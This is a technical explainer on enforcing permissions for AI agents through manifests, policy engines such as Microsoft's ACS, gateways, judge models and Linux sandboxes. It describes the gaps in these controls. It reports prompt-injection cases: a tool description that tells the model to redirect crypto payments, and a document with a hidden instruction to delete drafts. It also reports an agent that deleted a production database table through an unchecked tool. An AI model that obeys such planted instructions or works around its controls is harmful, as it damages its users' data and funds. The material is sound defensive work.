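To catch the error, a validator needs the agent's actual tool list as well as the manifest and the schema. MCP servers provide this list, so a program can flag every name in the manifest that matches no tool, and every tool that no rule mentions. The program has to repeat this check whenever a server changes its tools. The `validate` command in *agent-perms* reads only the policy file, so it can't check the names against the tools.

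A wrong name does more harm in a rule that forbids something than in one that permits it. agentguard compares names exactly and blocks every tool that its manifest doesn't permit. If an author misspells a permitted tool, the agent can't use it, and someone will soon notice. A misspelled ban can go unnoticed until the agent does what the author meant to forbid. This is a practical reason to write manifests as lists of permitted tools wherever possible.

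### Writing manifests from source code

A tool called `sort_mail` might also upload files, so matching names still doesn't establish what a tool does. The only way to find out is to examine its code or watch it run. Bühler and colleagues tested whether a language model could read the code and write the manifest.

They first built a vocabulary of 18 capabilities. They extracted 16 uses, such as customer support and robotics, from 11 papers on AI agents and matched each use to the Android permissions it would require. They then dropped permissions that only make sense on a phone, merged similar ones and added some for desktop computers, such as running system commands.

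The team took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from PulseMCP, a directory that listed about 6,000 in September 2025, and was able to use 296 of them. GPT-5 mini used each server's code and documentation to draft five manifests, with a reason for every capability. The larger GPT-5 then combined the five drafts into one. The software rejected any capability outside the vocabulary. The team also generated a second set of manifests using Android's full list of permissions. The two sets together cost $99.25, or about 17 cents a manifest.

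According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% wrote them. The Android set also contained many permissions that each appeared in fewer than 2% of the servers, such as reading text messages or using the camera. The phone-related ones came from servers that run system commands to control a phone attached to the computer. The vocabulary already covered running system commands, so the team judged it complete for these servers.

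The paper's headline accuracy figure of 80.9% is based on very few answers. The team posted manifests for 96 servers on the projects' GitHub pages and asked the maintainers whether each was correct and complete. About 74% never replied. Maintainers accepted 17 manifests and rejected four, while four were still under discussion. The 80.9% is the 17 accepted out of the 21 decided. One more rejection would have lowered it by about four points, and the maintainers who replied may not be typical. None of those who replied reported a missing capability, so the paper claims 100% recall.

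To check the generated manifests more closely, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each, which took each of them eight hours. They compared the two versions on 17 capabilities per server, and 787 of the 816 entries (96.4%) matched. This figure overstates the agreement because most servers need only a few capabilities, so many of the matches are capabilities that both versions left out, such as Bluetooth or camera access. Comparing whole manifests is more informative. Of the 48 generated manifests, 28 were identical to the handwritten version and another 14 differed in one capability.

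The model omitted 23 capabilities that the researchers had included and added six that they had not. The paper reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, but with more omissions than additions, recall should be the lower of the two unless the researchers calculated them for each server and then averaged. Only one person wrote each reference manifest, so some of the model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the manifests.

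The study supports using a generated manifest as a first draft. One maintainer pointed out that a server didn't need to read files because it only contacted online services. Another wanted a server's access limited to the environment variables it used. The developers reviewed only general capabilities, so the results don't show whether a model can choose the right folders or web addresses.

A manifest written from code describes the access the software uses, and a person still has to decide whether the software should have it. In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound's sandbox stopped a tampered Google Maps server from contacting an unapproved address. It could not stop a time server whose tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the attack needed no access beyond what the manifest allowed.

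### Declaring without enforcing

agentsec puts its own limit plainly: "The manifest is a declaration, not an enforcement boundary." The tool compares an extension's declared permissions with the customer's policy before installation, but it has no sandbox, so an extension can declare less than it uses. *agent-perms* mostly relies on each coding agent to apply the settings it writes, although a companion package, *pi-perms*, enforces the same file in an agent called Pi. The experimental project *agent-bound* (2026), an outside developer's version of AgentBound, calls its permission checker advisory and recommends pairing it with a real sandbox.

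*Agent Manifest* (Capucci, 2026) records an agent's owner, purpose, autonomy, handling of personal data and forbidden actions, along with who can stop it. By design, the format "does not execute, validate, score, enforce, or decide", and Capucci assigns those jobs to separate systems. One of its examples forbids `execute_irreversible_actions`. No tool has that name, so someone would have to decide which tool calls are irreversible before an engine could apply the ban. The project had one GitHub star in March 2026.

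Website owners have a more practical reason, since they can't control software on a visitor's computer. Marro and colleagues add that mandatory enforcement would be too expensive for many small sites, and that methods of detecting and blocking agents will change faster than the rules. They expect well-behaved agents to comply, as the major search engines do with robots.txt, but acknowledge that scrapers often ignore it to collect as much data as possible. An agent's developer can enforce the site's resource rules in the software that controls the browser, which can block a forbidden click before it reaches the page.

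A declaration can still help someone decide whether to install a tool. Six permission fields take a minute to read, compared with perhaps a day for the source code, and an unexpected request for shell access is a good reason to look at the code. A customer can reject such a request automatically, as agentsec does. The maintainers' corrections in the AgentBound study are modest evidence that writing permissions down prompts people to question them.

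Declarations in a common format are also easy to compare. If two extensions both sort mail but only one declares permission to write files, the customer can ask why. If version 1.1 of an extension adds a network domain that version 1.0 did not have, comparing the two manifests will show the change before anyone upgrades.

After an incident, an investigator can compare the manifest with records of what the software did. An extension that declared one mail server and contacted another has violated its manifest, whatever purpose its author gives. Marro and colleagues see a similar benefit for websites, which could block agents that break the published rules instead of trying to guess whether an automated visitor is malicious.

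## How is a tool call checked before it runs?

Declared limits take effect only if a program checks each action against them before the action runs. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), the host pauses the agent, sends a description of the proposed action to a policy engine and waits for a verdict. ACS is a useful example because Microsoft documented each step of this exchange for version 0.3.1-beta in June 2026.

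### The manifest

An ACS manifest for the email agent could look like this:

```yaml
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
tools:
  send_email:
    type: Tool
    id: send_email
policies:
  company_only:
    type: rego
    bundle: ./mail-rules
    query: data.mail.verdict
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
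    policy:
      id: company_only
```

The `tools` block lists the tools that the rules refer to. The `policies` block names a policy, the folder that holds its rules, and the value in those rules that contains the verdict. The `intervention_points` block connects the policy to a moment in the agent's loop, here just before a tool call. The strings that start with `$` are paths into the data that the host will supply. One leads to the tool's name and the other to its arguments, which the policy evaluates.

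The company's domain belongs in the rules and doesn't appear in this manifest. The author writes the rules in a separate file and a different language, so validating the manifest doesn't check them.

An author can also inherit settings from parent manifests, set up human approvals, and attach classifiers that supply extra facts. According to the Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the toolkit merges inherited files first, so the engine always receives one complete manifest.

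### Eight points in the loop

The host can call the engine at eight fixed moments, known as intervention points. The last column gives possible uses for the email agent.

| Intervention point | When the host calls the engine | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session begins | Refuse to start for a suspended account |
| `input` | When a request arrives | Reject requests from outside the team |
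| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives any text | Remove salary figures |
| `post_model_call` | After the model replies, before the host acts | Block a reply that contains a password |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before each tool call runs | Check the recipient |
| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns its result | Redact card numbers in a message |
| `output` | Before the final answer reaches the user | Withhold confidential names |
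| `agent_shutdown` | At the end of a session | Check the session's summary |

The manifest above has a rule for only one of these points, and none for what the agent reads or tells its user. Each point takes one policy, so a company that wants to check a message's recipient and length has to put both conditions in that policy.

### From snapshot to verdict

Suppose the model proposes to send a meeting summary to Priya. The host builds a snapshot, which is a JSON record of everything the policy may need:

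```json
{
  "tool_call": {
    "id": "call-17",
    "name": "send_email",
    "args": {
      "to": "priya@ourcompany.example",
      "subject": "Meeting summary"
    }
  },
  "user": { "name": "Sam", "department": "Sales" }
}
```

The engine rearranges the snapshot into a standard policy input, which contains the name of the intervention point, the value under evaluation, the whole snapshot, the tool's catalogue entry and any evidence from classifiers. Because the input always has this shape, the same rule can work in different hosts. In its announcement, Microsoft loads one manifest into a Python program and a Node.js program, and both deny the same email to an outside address.

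The company could write its rule in Rego as follows:

```rego
package mail

default verdict := {
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "recipient_not_approved"
}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  input.tool.name == "send_email"
  endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@ourcompany.example")
}
```

Both conditions hold for Priya's message, so the engine returns allow and the host sends it. The second condition fails for the consultant at `alex@consultant.example`, so Rego uses the default, the engine returns deny, and the host withholds the message. The engine also denies any call without a recipient and any call to a tool other than `send_email`.

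The company's policy therefore denies calls by default, but only because its author wrote it that way. Changing one word in the default would let every unmatched call through. The rule is also written for calls with a single address, so the tool's input schema has to guarantee that each call has only one.

Authors can use Cedar instead of Rego, or a "custom" policy type, for which the host supplies the evaluator. In each case, the engine returns one of five verdicts, and Microsoft specifies how the host must respond to each. On allow, the host may proceed. On warn, it may proceed but must record or display a warning. On deny, it must block the action. On escalate, it must send the action to an approval system, or block it if there is none. On transform, it must use an altered version supplied by the engine, such as a message with the account numbers removed.

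An escalate verdict might suit the consultant's message better than a deny verdict, since the employee may have a good reason to send it. The transform verdict exists only in the toolkit's copy of ACS. The original ACS redacts content through separate "effects", so a company that moves from one to the other may have to rewrite any rule that alters content.

### Evidence from classifiers

It is easy to read the recipient's domain from the tool call, but harder to tell whether the message contains somebody's salary. ACS can collect this kind of evidence before it evaluates the policy, using components called annotators. An annotator can be a classifier, a language model or an outside service, such as a company's data-loss-prevention system.

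The author lists the annotator in the manifest, turns it on for a particular intervention point and specifies which part of the input it receives. The host supplies the code that contacts it. The engine then puts the answer in the policy input, where the rule can use it. With an annotator named `salary_data` that returns true or false, the company could add one condition to its allow rule:

```rego
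input.annotations.salary_data == false
```

The agent could then email a colleague only if the classifier found no salary information in the message. If the classifier recognised the salary review from the earlier example, this rule would block it, whereas the domain check lets it through. If the classifier's answer were missing, the condition would not hold and the engine would deny the call.

### What the engine guarantees

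Microsoft describes the engine as stateless, deterministic and fail closed. Stateless means nothing it keeps from one call can affect the verdict on the next. To limit the agent to ten messages an hour, the host has to count the messages and put the count in the snapshot.

Deterministic means that the same manifest, snapshot, evaluation mode and annotator answers always produce the same verdict. The same rule can still return a different verdict for the same message if a language model supplies the evidence and its answer changes between runs.

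If an error occurs during evaluation, the engine returns deny with a reason that starts with `runtime_error:`. Policies may not use this prefix, so an administrator can tell whether a policy prohibited the message or the check itself broke.

The engine's telemetry omits tool arguments and other content by default, so the entry for the consultant's message would identify the policy and the reason code but not the consultant's address. This keeps personal data out of the monitoring system, but a company that wants to know who the agent tried to contact needs the host to record it separately.

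### What remains up to the host

The guarantees apply only to calls that reach the engine. If a developer adds a tool and runs it through code that skips the check, the engine never receives a request and can't block the call, even if it is designed to fail closed.

Adapters for popular agent frameworks reduce this risk by hooking into the framework's own code. Version 4.0.0 of Microsoft's .NET package wraps the final collection of MCP tools, so the check covers tools that a developer registered before or after adding the package. It does not cover actions the agent takes outside that collection.

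The host also has to supply an accurate and complete snapshot. If it reports Priya's address but the mail tool uses a different one, the engine will apply the rule correctly and still approve the wrong message. The verdict can also be wrong if the snapshot omits a fact that the rule needs.

The agent may be able to interfere with the snapshot. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification dated 16 May for the toolkit's earlier engine, warns that if an adapter runs in the same process as the agent, a compromised agent could change the context on which the engine bases its verdict. The draft recommends a separate process or signed fields for high-security use. Version 4.0.0 of the .NET package also stopped trusting agent identities taken from the context of an individual request.

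Finally, the host has to obey the verdict, which takes more than checking for deny. It also has to send the redacted message instead of the original when the verdict is transform, and wait for approval before sending an escalated message. A manifest can't show whether a host does this, so someone has to test the host itself.

### The rest of Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's architecture post of 9 April 2026, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes version 3.0.0 as nine packages. Agent OS intercepts and evaluates tool calls. Agent Mesh gives agents cryptographic identities and trust scores from 0 to 1,000, which Agent Hypervisor uses to assign privilege levels.

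ACS is due to replace the Agent OS rule format in version 5.0. PyPI's *recent updates for agt-policies* (2026) lists an alpha of that policy layer, 5.0.0a1, dated 2 June. The .NET package 4.0.0 still documents the older format, so version 4 users need to understand it.

An older rule has a priority and compares one field with one value, for example by checking whether the tool's name equals `delete_resource`. The engine tries the rules from highest to lowest priority and stops at the first match. If no rule matches, it queries any attached Rego or Cedar engine, and after that it uses the default action.

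When policies return different verdicts, a setting determines which one applies. By default, the rule with the highest priority wins, so an allow rule with priority 300 beats a deny rule with priority 200. Under the "deny overrides" setting, the deny rule wins. An administrator who reads the rules without checking the setting could predict the wrong verdict.

A company can also keep a policy file in each folder of a project. A file in a subfolder can't override a deny rule inherited from a parent folder, whatever priority it sets. But it can change the default action or turn off inheritance of the parent's policies entirely, so the company has to control who may edit these files.

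The documents conflict on what happens when an attached engine fails. Microsoft's *Fail closed on policy evaluation errors* (2026), a design decision from 10 April, requires a deny verdict after any error and rules out a setting to change this. The draft specification repeats the principle and explicitly includes errors in communicating with attached engines. But under another part of the draft, the evaluator skips an engine that returns an error and, if all of them fail, uses the default action, which is allow unless the author changes it. A company that attaches Rego in this way should test what happens when Open Policy Agent is unavailable.

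Agent OS also includes a classifier meant to recognise a dangerous goal however the request is worded. Gooding (2026), in *Microsoft Releases Open Source Toolkit for AI Agent Runtime Security*, considered this the hardest component to evaluate. As of 7 April, Microsoft had published no independent validation of it against real attacks, and no third party had audited the toolkit.

### The limits Microsoft acknowledges

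The most important limitation in Microsoft's May 2026 list is that the toolkit evaluates actions one at a time, so it can approve individually harmless actions that cause harm in combination. For example, if a policy lets an agent read a database and post to Slack, the agent can post the customer list to a public channel. Microsoft suggests capping the number of tool calls and searching outgoing text for patterns such as personal data. But a cap of ten calls won't stop a leak that takes two, and the search catches only what whoever wrote the patterns anticipated.

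The toolkit's logs don't confirm a tool call's result. Microsoft gives the example of a web service that reports success but returns outdated data; the toolkit logs the call as allowed and executed. Microsoft's earlier post *Securing MCP* says that the logs record every "execution outcome", which is consistent with this example if "outcome" means only that the tool ran.

The draft specification of 16 May requires the default of allowing everything when no policies are loaded. Similarly, an empty list of permitted tools permits them all, so an author who empties the list to turn off every tool would instead allow every tool. Setting the maximum number of tool calls to zero turns them all off.

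Microsoft acknowledges further gaps in access to data and credentials:

- An agent that receives a mail token for one task may still hold it during the next, when it no longer needs to send mail.
- The toolkit doesn't check where a retrieved document came from or whether it is confidential.
- Once a policy lets an agent subscribe to a stream of data, the toolkit doesn't inspect the individual messages.

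It is unclear whether later releases removed any of these limits. ACS lets a policy author address the first one, because the snapshot can include earlier tool calls and labels that track where data came from. The host still has to collect that history, and someone has to write a rule that uses it. The package that brings ACS into the toolkit was only an alpha in June. On its May page, Microsoft promised a warning at startup when no policies are loaded, but that would not change the default. Users of newer versions would be safer assuming that all the limits still apply until their own tests show otherwise.

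### A central control server

Galileo's Agent Control also puts the check inside the agent's program, but it keeps the rules on a central server. A developer adds the line `@control()` above a function. When the agent calls that function, the added code sends the input or output to the server, or to a local cache if the company has configured one. The answer is deny, steer, warn, log or allow, where steer redirects the agent instead of blocking it. If the answer is deny, the software raises an error before the function can do any harm.

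The main benefit is easier updates. In *Announcing Agent Control*, Sheth argues that a company with fifty agents would otherwise have to change, test and redeploy each one whenever a rule changed. Sheth is chief technology officer of Galileo, the product's vendor, but the argument is sound for companies that run many agents.

Agent Control checks only the functions that developers have marked, so the security team's rules depend on developers putting the checks in the right places. Sheth describes an agent at an unnamed Fortune 500 company that deleted a production database table. The company had a check for that command, but the agent reached the database through a different tool. Agent Control would have the same gap if a developer marked one database function and missed the other.

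### A gateway in front of the MCP servers

A gateway is a separate program that sits between the agent and the tools it calls. One example is agentgateway, a project in the Agentic AI Foundation. *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* (Posta, 2026) explains how agentgateway 1.3 works with Microsoft's toolkit. When the agent makes an MCP call, the gateway sends the request to a policy server, which can pass, reject or change it. The policy server can do the same with the tool's result, for instance to remove a column of personal data.

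By default, the gateway rejects the call if the policy server is unreachable or returns an invalid answer, but an administrator can choose to let such calls through. The administrator also lists the MCP methods to check. If the list covers only tool calls, the gateway doesn't check the separate method for reading documents.

Posta favours this placement because code inside the agent's process runs in an untrusted area, and an agent can't as easily tamper with a gateway that runs elsewhere. The gateway covers four of the eight ACS intervention points: before and after model calls, and before and after tool calls. Posta recommends running the toolkit's code inside the agent for the other four.

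An MCP gateway receives the name and arguments of every call that goes through it. It doesn't receive calls to functions inside the agent's program, a coding agent's edits to local files, shell commands, or direct connections to a service. Sheth objects that gateways can't observe which tool an agent selected or what arguments it passed, but that describes a proxy that handles only the first input and the final answer.

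Tuskira's AI Agent Gateway reduces the last of these problems by keeping credentials away from the agent. Pogorelec reported on 7 October 2026 that the gateway takes the real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it only after approving the call. An agent that contacted GitHub directly would have no GitHub token to use, provided the company had removed all other copies from the agent's computer. An administrator also has to tie each gateway key to one profile of permitted tools, because by default the caller can choose its own profile.

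### Rule files in coding agents

In Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the host applies the user's permission settings before it acts. These checks cover the shell commands and file edits that an MCP gateway misses, and the user doesn't need to run an extra server.

The check before a tool call doesn't cover what happens after an approved command starts. If the user lets the agent run a project's tests, the host checks the command that launches them, but not each file the test scripts open or each connection they make, because those scripts run as separate programs. The operating system has to enforce any limits on them.

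The settings also apply only to the agent that reads them. A company whose developers use both products has to keep two sets of rules consistent, and neither set restricts any other agent that someone installs.

A company can combine these placements, and probably should for the email agent. A check in the host can use the conversation and the employee's role, while a gateway that holds the mail credential still works if a developer forgets to call the host's check. Running both adds some time to each call and leaves two policies to maintain.

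### How long a check takes

Microsoft advertises that its policy engine returns a verdict in under 0.1 milliseconds. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026) reported this at launch as a 99th-percentile figure, meaning 99 out of 100 evaluations finish within that time. Microsoft measured it on the toolkit's earlier engine, before ACS came out.

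The figure covers only the evaluation of the rules. According to Microsoft's limitations page, that is the full overhead for one agent in a single process. Agents that send each other messages across a network take much longer:

| Step | Typical time | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation | Under 0.1 ms | Every action |
| Trust score lookup | Under 1 ms | Messages between agents |
| Signature verification | 1–3 ms | Messages between agents |
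| Network round trip | 1–10 ms | Distributed deployments |
| Handshake | 10–50 ms | First message between two agents |

Microsoft tells users to expect 5 to 50 milliseconds for each interaction between agents, which is at least 50 times the advertised figure. A task with 20 such interactions would spend 0.1 to 1 second on them, which few people would notice while waiting for a language model to respond.

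Evidence from a language model would add far more delay, because the host must wait for another model to answer before the engine can evaluate the rule. Human approval can take minutes or hours. ACS can report the time it spends on each evaluation and each annotator, so a company can measure the delay in its own deployment.

### Fixed rules and judge models

The Rego rule for the email agent compares one piece of text with another, so anyone can read it and work out the verdict in advance, and no argument in the message will change the result. But it can't check whether the employee asked for the message, or whether the message contains something a colleague shouldn't read.

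A second language model can also judge each call. Google offers this as a commercial service called semantic governance policies, which was still in preview on 23 November, according to *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026). A legal or compliance team writes rules in ordinary language. The second model checks each proposed call against those rules and against the user's request, and the call must pass both checks.

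Google's example is a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule restricts quarterly results to company addresses until the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. In a third case, the agent reads a document with a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. The company's Rego rule could handle the first two cases if its input included the date and which messages contained results. For the third, it would need some record of what the user wanted.

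However, Google warns that the same judge model may not always reach the same verdict, and recommends a trial period in which the judge records its verdicts without blocking anything. The judge also needs to be given the relevant facts, such as the date of the announcement, and it doesn't evaluate responses that the model streams piece by piece. Because the judge reads the conversation, text written by an attacker could influence it, as it could any other language model.

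The email agent is safer if the judge serves only as an annotator and a fixed rule makes the final decision. If the rule requires both a company address and a favourable answer from the judge, a mistaken or manipulated judge can block a legitimate message or miss a salary review, but it can't cause an email to be sent to an outside address.

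## How does an operating-system sandbox enforce a declared policy?

When an agent runs a project's tests, the host checks the command that starts the tests but not what the test scripts do next. The operating system can limit those scripts because a program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or contact a server. The program does this by making a request known as a system call, which the kernel can deny. An operating-system sandbox enforces a written policy by having the kernel deny requests that the policy doesn't allow.

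### Enforcement outside the agent's process

A check inside the host fails if the host's code skips it or ignores its result. The kernel's check doesn't depend on the host's code, because every program goes through the kernel to access a file. That check also applies to scripts the agent has just written.

NVIDIA gives this as its reason for building OpenShell, which it compares to a web browser that isolates each tab. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that every permitted destination is a possible leak, because the agent can send files or conversation history to any server it can reach. NVIDIA therefore goes too far when it also claims that even a compromised agent in OpenShell can't leak private data.

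Sandboxes also depend on a secure kernel. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source Linux sandbox for the commands that coding agents run, and explicitly excludes kernel vulnerabilities from its threat model. A virtual machine offers more protection against these vulnerabilities because it runs its own kernel, separate from the one on the user's computer.

### Landlock, seccomp and the outbound proxy

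On Linux, any process can use Landlock to restrict file access for itself and its future children without administrator rights, according to the Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)*. The software that launches the agent lists the permitted folders and the kind of access allowed to each, and the kernel refuses the rest. A process can't remove these restrictions once it has applied them, according to the kernel documentation hosted by TOMOYO, another Linux security project.

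seccomp filters system calls by type. An email agent has no reason to attach a disk, load code into the kernel or read another program's memory, so a sandbox can forbid the calls that do those things. seccomp is less suited to rules about particular files. A program passes a file's path to the kernel as a pointer to text in its own memory, and that text could change between the check and the use. Wang and Zheng therefore leave file paths to Landlock.

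Network limits usually need a proxy. Landlock can restrict connections by port number, but almost all web traffic uses the same port, so this barely narrows where an agent can send data. A sandbox can instead block direct connections and allow traffic only through a proxy that checks each requested destination against a list.

Sandlock divides enforcement between the kernel and a supervisor, a trusted program outside the sandbox. The kernel alone enforces rules that can be settled before the program starts, such as "may write to this folder". When a decision depends on what the program does later, such as which web page it requests, the kernel pauses the system call and refers it to the supervisor. If neither can decide reliably, Sandlock blocks the operation.

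### OpenShell's policy file

NVIDIA's OpenShell combines all three mechanisms. A gateway stores policies and manages sandboxes, and each sandbox has a supervisor that applies its policy. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, in May 2026 the supervisor ran inside the sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. By November, NVIDIA said the supervisor enforced policy from outside the agent's workload. NVIDIA also offered a separate policy prover by then to check what a policy permits. It listed version 0.1.7 as the latest on 24 November.

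Here is a policy for the email agent, in the format that NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* documented in September 2026:

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /opt/mail-agent]
  read_write: [/tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: "1500"
  run_as_group: "1500"
network_policies:
  company_mail:
    endpoints:
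      - host: mail.ourcompany.example
        port: 443
        protocol: mcp
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: initialize }
          - allow: { method: notifications/initialized }
          - allow: { method: tools/list }
          - allow: { method: tools/call, tool: "*_email" }
        deny_rules:
          - { method: tools/call, tool: delete_email }
    binaries:
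      - path: /opt/mail-agent/bin/agent
```

The agent can read the four folders under `read_only`, and it can also write to `/tmp` and its working folder. It can't open anything else. The `process` section makes the agent run as an ordinary user, and OpenShell rejects any policy that specifies the administrator account. The policy has no section for seccomp because OpenShell applies its own filter, which users can't change. An optional `network_middlewares` section, which this policy omits, sends permitted web requests through extra checks.

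OpenShell fixes the `filesystem_policy`, `landlock` and `process` sections when it creates the sandbox. To change them, an administrator has to destroy the sandbox and create another. This is consistent with Landlock, which doesn't let a running process remove its restrictions. The two network sections can change while the agent runs, because the proxy checks each new connection against the current policy.

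This flexibility can widen a policy by accident. When the agent asks for a destination that isn't listed, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request to an operator. If the operator approves, the destination stays in that sandbox's policy until someone destroys the sandbox, so a hurried approval can outlast the task that prompted it.

#### Tying a program to a destination

Every network rule lists destinations and programs. The proxy permits a connection only if the server, the port and the program making the connection all match the same rule. For example, a rule that lets a mail program connect to a mail server doesn't let unlisted programs in the same sandbox connect to it.

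OpenShell identifies a program by its executable file. When the program first connects, OpenShell also records a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file's contents), and it refuses later connections if the hash changes. This catches a program that someone replaces during the session, but it can't establish that the program was genuine at the start.

NVIDIA's rule matches either the connecting program or any program that launched it, so listing the agent's executable also covers the commands the agent starts. This makes the rule looser than it looks, but coding agents constantly launch other tools and would be hard to use otherwise.

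Programs can't bypass the proxy by ignoring their proxy settings. With Docker and Podman, OpenShell turns off the container's own networking and leaves a private channel to the supervisor. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the cluster's network plugin has to block the bypass, and NVIDIA tells operators to verify that it does.

Like Tuskira's gateway, the proxy can keep credentials away from the agent. The agent holds a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real credential only in requests to an approved server and path. The agent can still use the account through the proxy while the sandbox runs.

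#### Deny rules override allow rules

In the policy above, `"*_email"` permits every tool whose name ends in `_email`. The deny rule blocks `delete_email` wherever the rule appears in the file. A list of exact names would be safer, because the pattern would also permit a new `forward_email` tool.

Deny rules are more useful when an interface is too large for the policy's author to list in full. NVIDIA's example for GitHub starts from the preset `read-write`, which permits requests that read, create or change things but not requests that delete them. The agent can still propose code changes, but deny rules stop it from submitting a review of any proposed change or altering branch protection, the settings that prevent unreviewed changes to important code.

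### The same policy under different settings

The same file and network rules in OpenShell can give different protection, because two settings determine what happens when a rule can't be applied or a request breaks one.

The `compatibility` setting covers problems with Landlock. In May 2026, the default was `best_effort`. According to that month's version of NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, if the kernel didn't support Landlock, OpenShell wrote a warning to the log and ran the agent without it. The alternative, `hard_requirement`, stopped the sandbox from starting. NVIDIA still documented the same behaviour in mid-September, but by 22 November it had changed:

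| Problem at startup | Setting | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel lacks Landlock | `best_effort` | Warns and continues without it | Refuses to start |
| Kernel lacks Landlock | `hard_requirement` | Refuses to start | Refuses to start |
| A listed folder is unavailable | `best_effort` | Warns and skips that folder | May skip it and report a serious finding |
| A listed folder is unavailable | `hard_requirement` | Refuses to start | Refuses to start |

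OpenShell now installs mandatory Landlock rules before the agent starts to protect OpenShell's private files. This requires Linux 6.2 or an equivalent kernel. The company's `filesystem_policy` adds further restrictions, for which `best_effort` is still the default. If OpenShell skips a missing folder, this does little harm because the agent gets no access to it. But NVIDIA warns that if OpenShell skips the additional policy, the agent may be able to reach workspace files the policy was meant to withhold. NVIDIA recommends `hard_requirement` wherever every file restriction must apply.

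Anyone running an older version still has the older behaviour. In March, NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* listed seccomp as required and Landlock as recommended. NVIDIA has been stricter with its own AI-Q research agent. *OpenShell Deployment*, its guide for running AI-Q in OpenShell, labels that combination experimental until it passes an acceptance test with "hard-Landlock".

Sandlock has no option to run without the Landlock features in Linux 6.12, so it won't start on an older kernel. This is the better default for a security tool, because people notice when a program won't start but can miss a warning in a log for months.

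The other setting is `enforcement`, which applies when the proxy inspects individual requests. If a request breaks the rules, the proxy blocks it under `enforce`, but only logs the violation and forwards the request under `audit`, which was still the default on 22 November 2026. In either mode, the proxy refuses connections to servers that aren't on the list of destinations.

This default is easy to overlook. In the sample policy at the end of NVIDIA's September schema reference, the entry for GitHub specifies `enforce`, but the entry for the npm registry, which distributes JavaScript packages, specifies only `read-only`. If the documented default applies, the proxy would log an agent's attempt to publish a package and then pass it on to the registry, which would still ask for credentials.

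NVIDIA advises users to start with `audit`, read the logs and switch to `enforce` once the rules match normal use. This avoids breaking the agent on its first day, but users must remember to switch. Leaving out the `protocol` field gives weaker control than `audit`, because the proxy checks the server, port and program but applies no rules to the requests themselves.

### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex CLI

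OpenShell sandboxes the whole agent, while Claude Code and Codex CLI sandbox the shell commands that the agent runs. Claude Code uses Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime for this. According to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent account from May, every Codex command runs in a sandbox native to the operating system.

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. On Linux, Anthropic uses bubblewrap, a small tool that gives a program its own restricted view of the computer's files. Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux in November 2025, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). It now uses bubblewrap with a seccomp filter by default and keeps Landlock as a fallback for older policies.

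| | OpenShell | Sandbox Runtime in Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs inside | The whole agent | Shell commands | Shell commands |
| Linux | Landlock, seccomp, container or virtual machine | bubblewrap, optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| macOS | Linux virtual machine (March 2026) | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Readable files by default | Listed folders only | Most of the computer (October 2025) | — |
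| Writable files by default | Working folder and `/tmp` | Working folder (October 2025) | Approved folders (November 2025) |
| Network by default | No destinations | Approved domains, with a prompt for new ones (October 2025) | None (November 2025) |

The most important difference is which files the agent can read by default. According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's sandbox could by default read the entire computer except for certain denied folders, so a developer would have to add a folder of client data to the denied list to protect it. In OpenShell, the agent can't access that folder unless someone lists it. This stricter default takes more work because the policy's author has to identify every folder the agent needs.

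Claude Code's narrower boundary also doesn't cover some actions. Anthropic recommends running the entire process in a container, a virtual machine or the Sandbox Runtime to put everything behind one boundary.

Claude Code and Codex control network access in similar ways. Claude Code sends traffic through a proxy, outside the sandbox, that permits approved domains. On macOS, Codex either cuts off the network or permits connections only to a proxy on the same computer (Vaughan, 2026, *Inside the Codex Sandbox*). Such controls can have bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one, fixed in version 0.0.16, that left network limits unenforced under one configuration.

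Developers may choose a lighter sandbox because agents run many short commands. Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock, measured about 6 milliseconds to start and finish a command in it, 44 times faster than Docker on their machine. They call the evaluation preliminary, but a difference that large would be noticeable when an agent runs dozens of commands a minute. A slower start matters less for other uses. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic runs its Cowork product in a full virtual machine.

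### What a sandbox cannot judge

The email agent must reach the mail server, so its sandbox has to permit that connection. Messages to Priya and to the outside consultant both travel over it, so a proxy that checks only the server, port and program cannot allow one and refuse the other.

Another weakness of listing permitted destinations is that many services can share one address. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent allowed to contact a model provider may also reach an attacker's endpoint through the same address. They call such lists necessary but not sufficient, and add rules about individual web requests.

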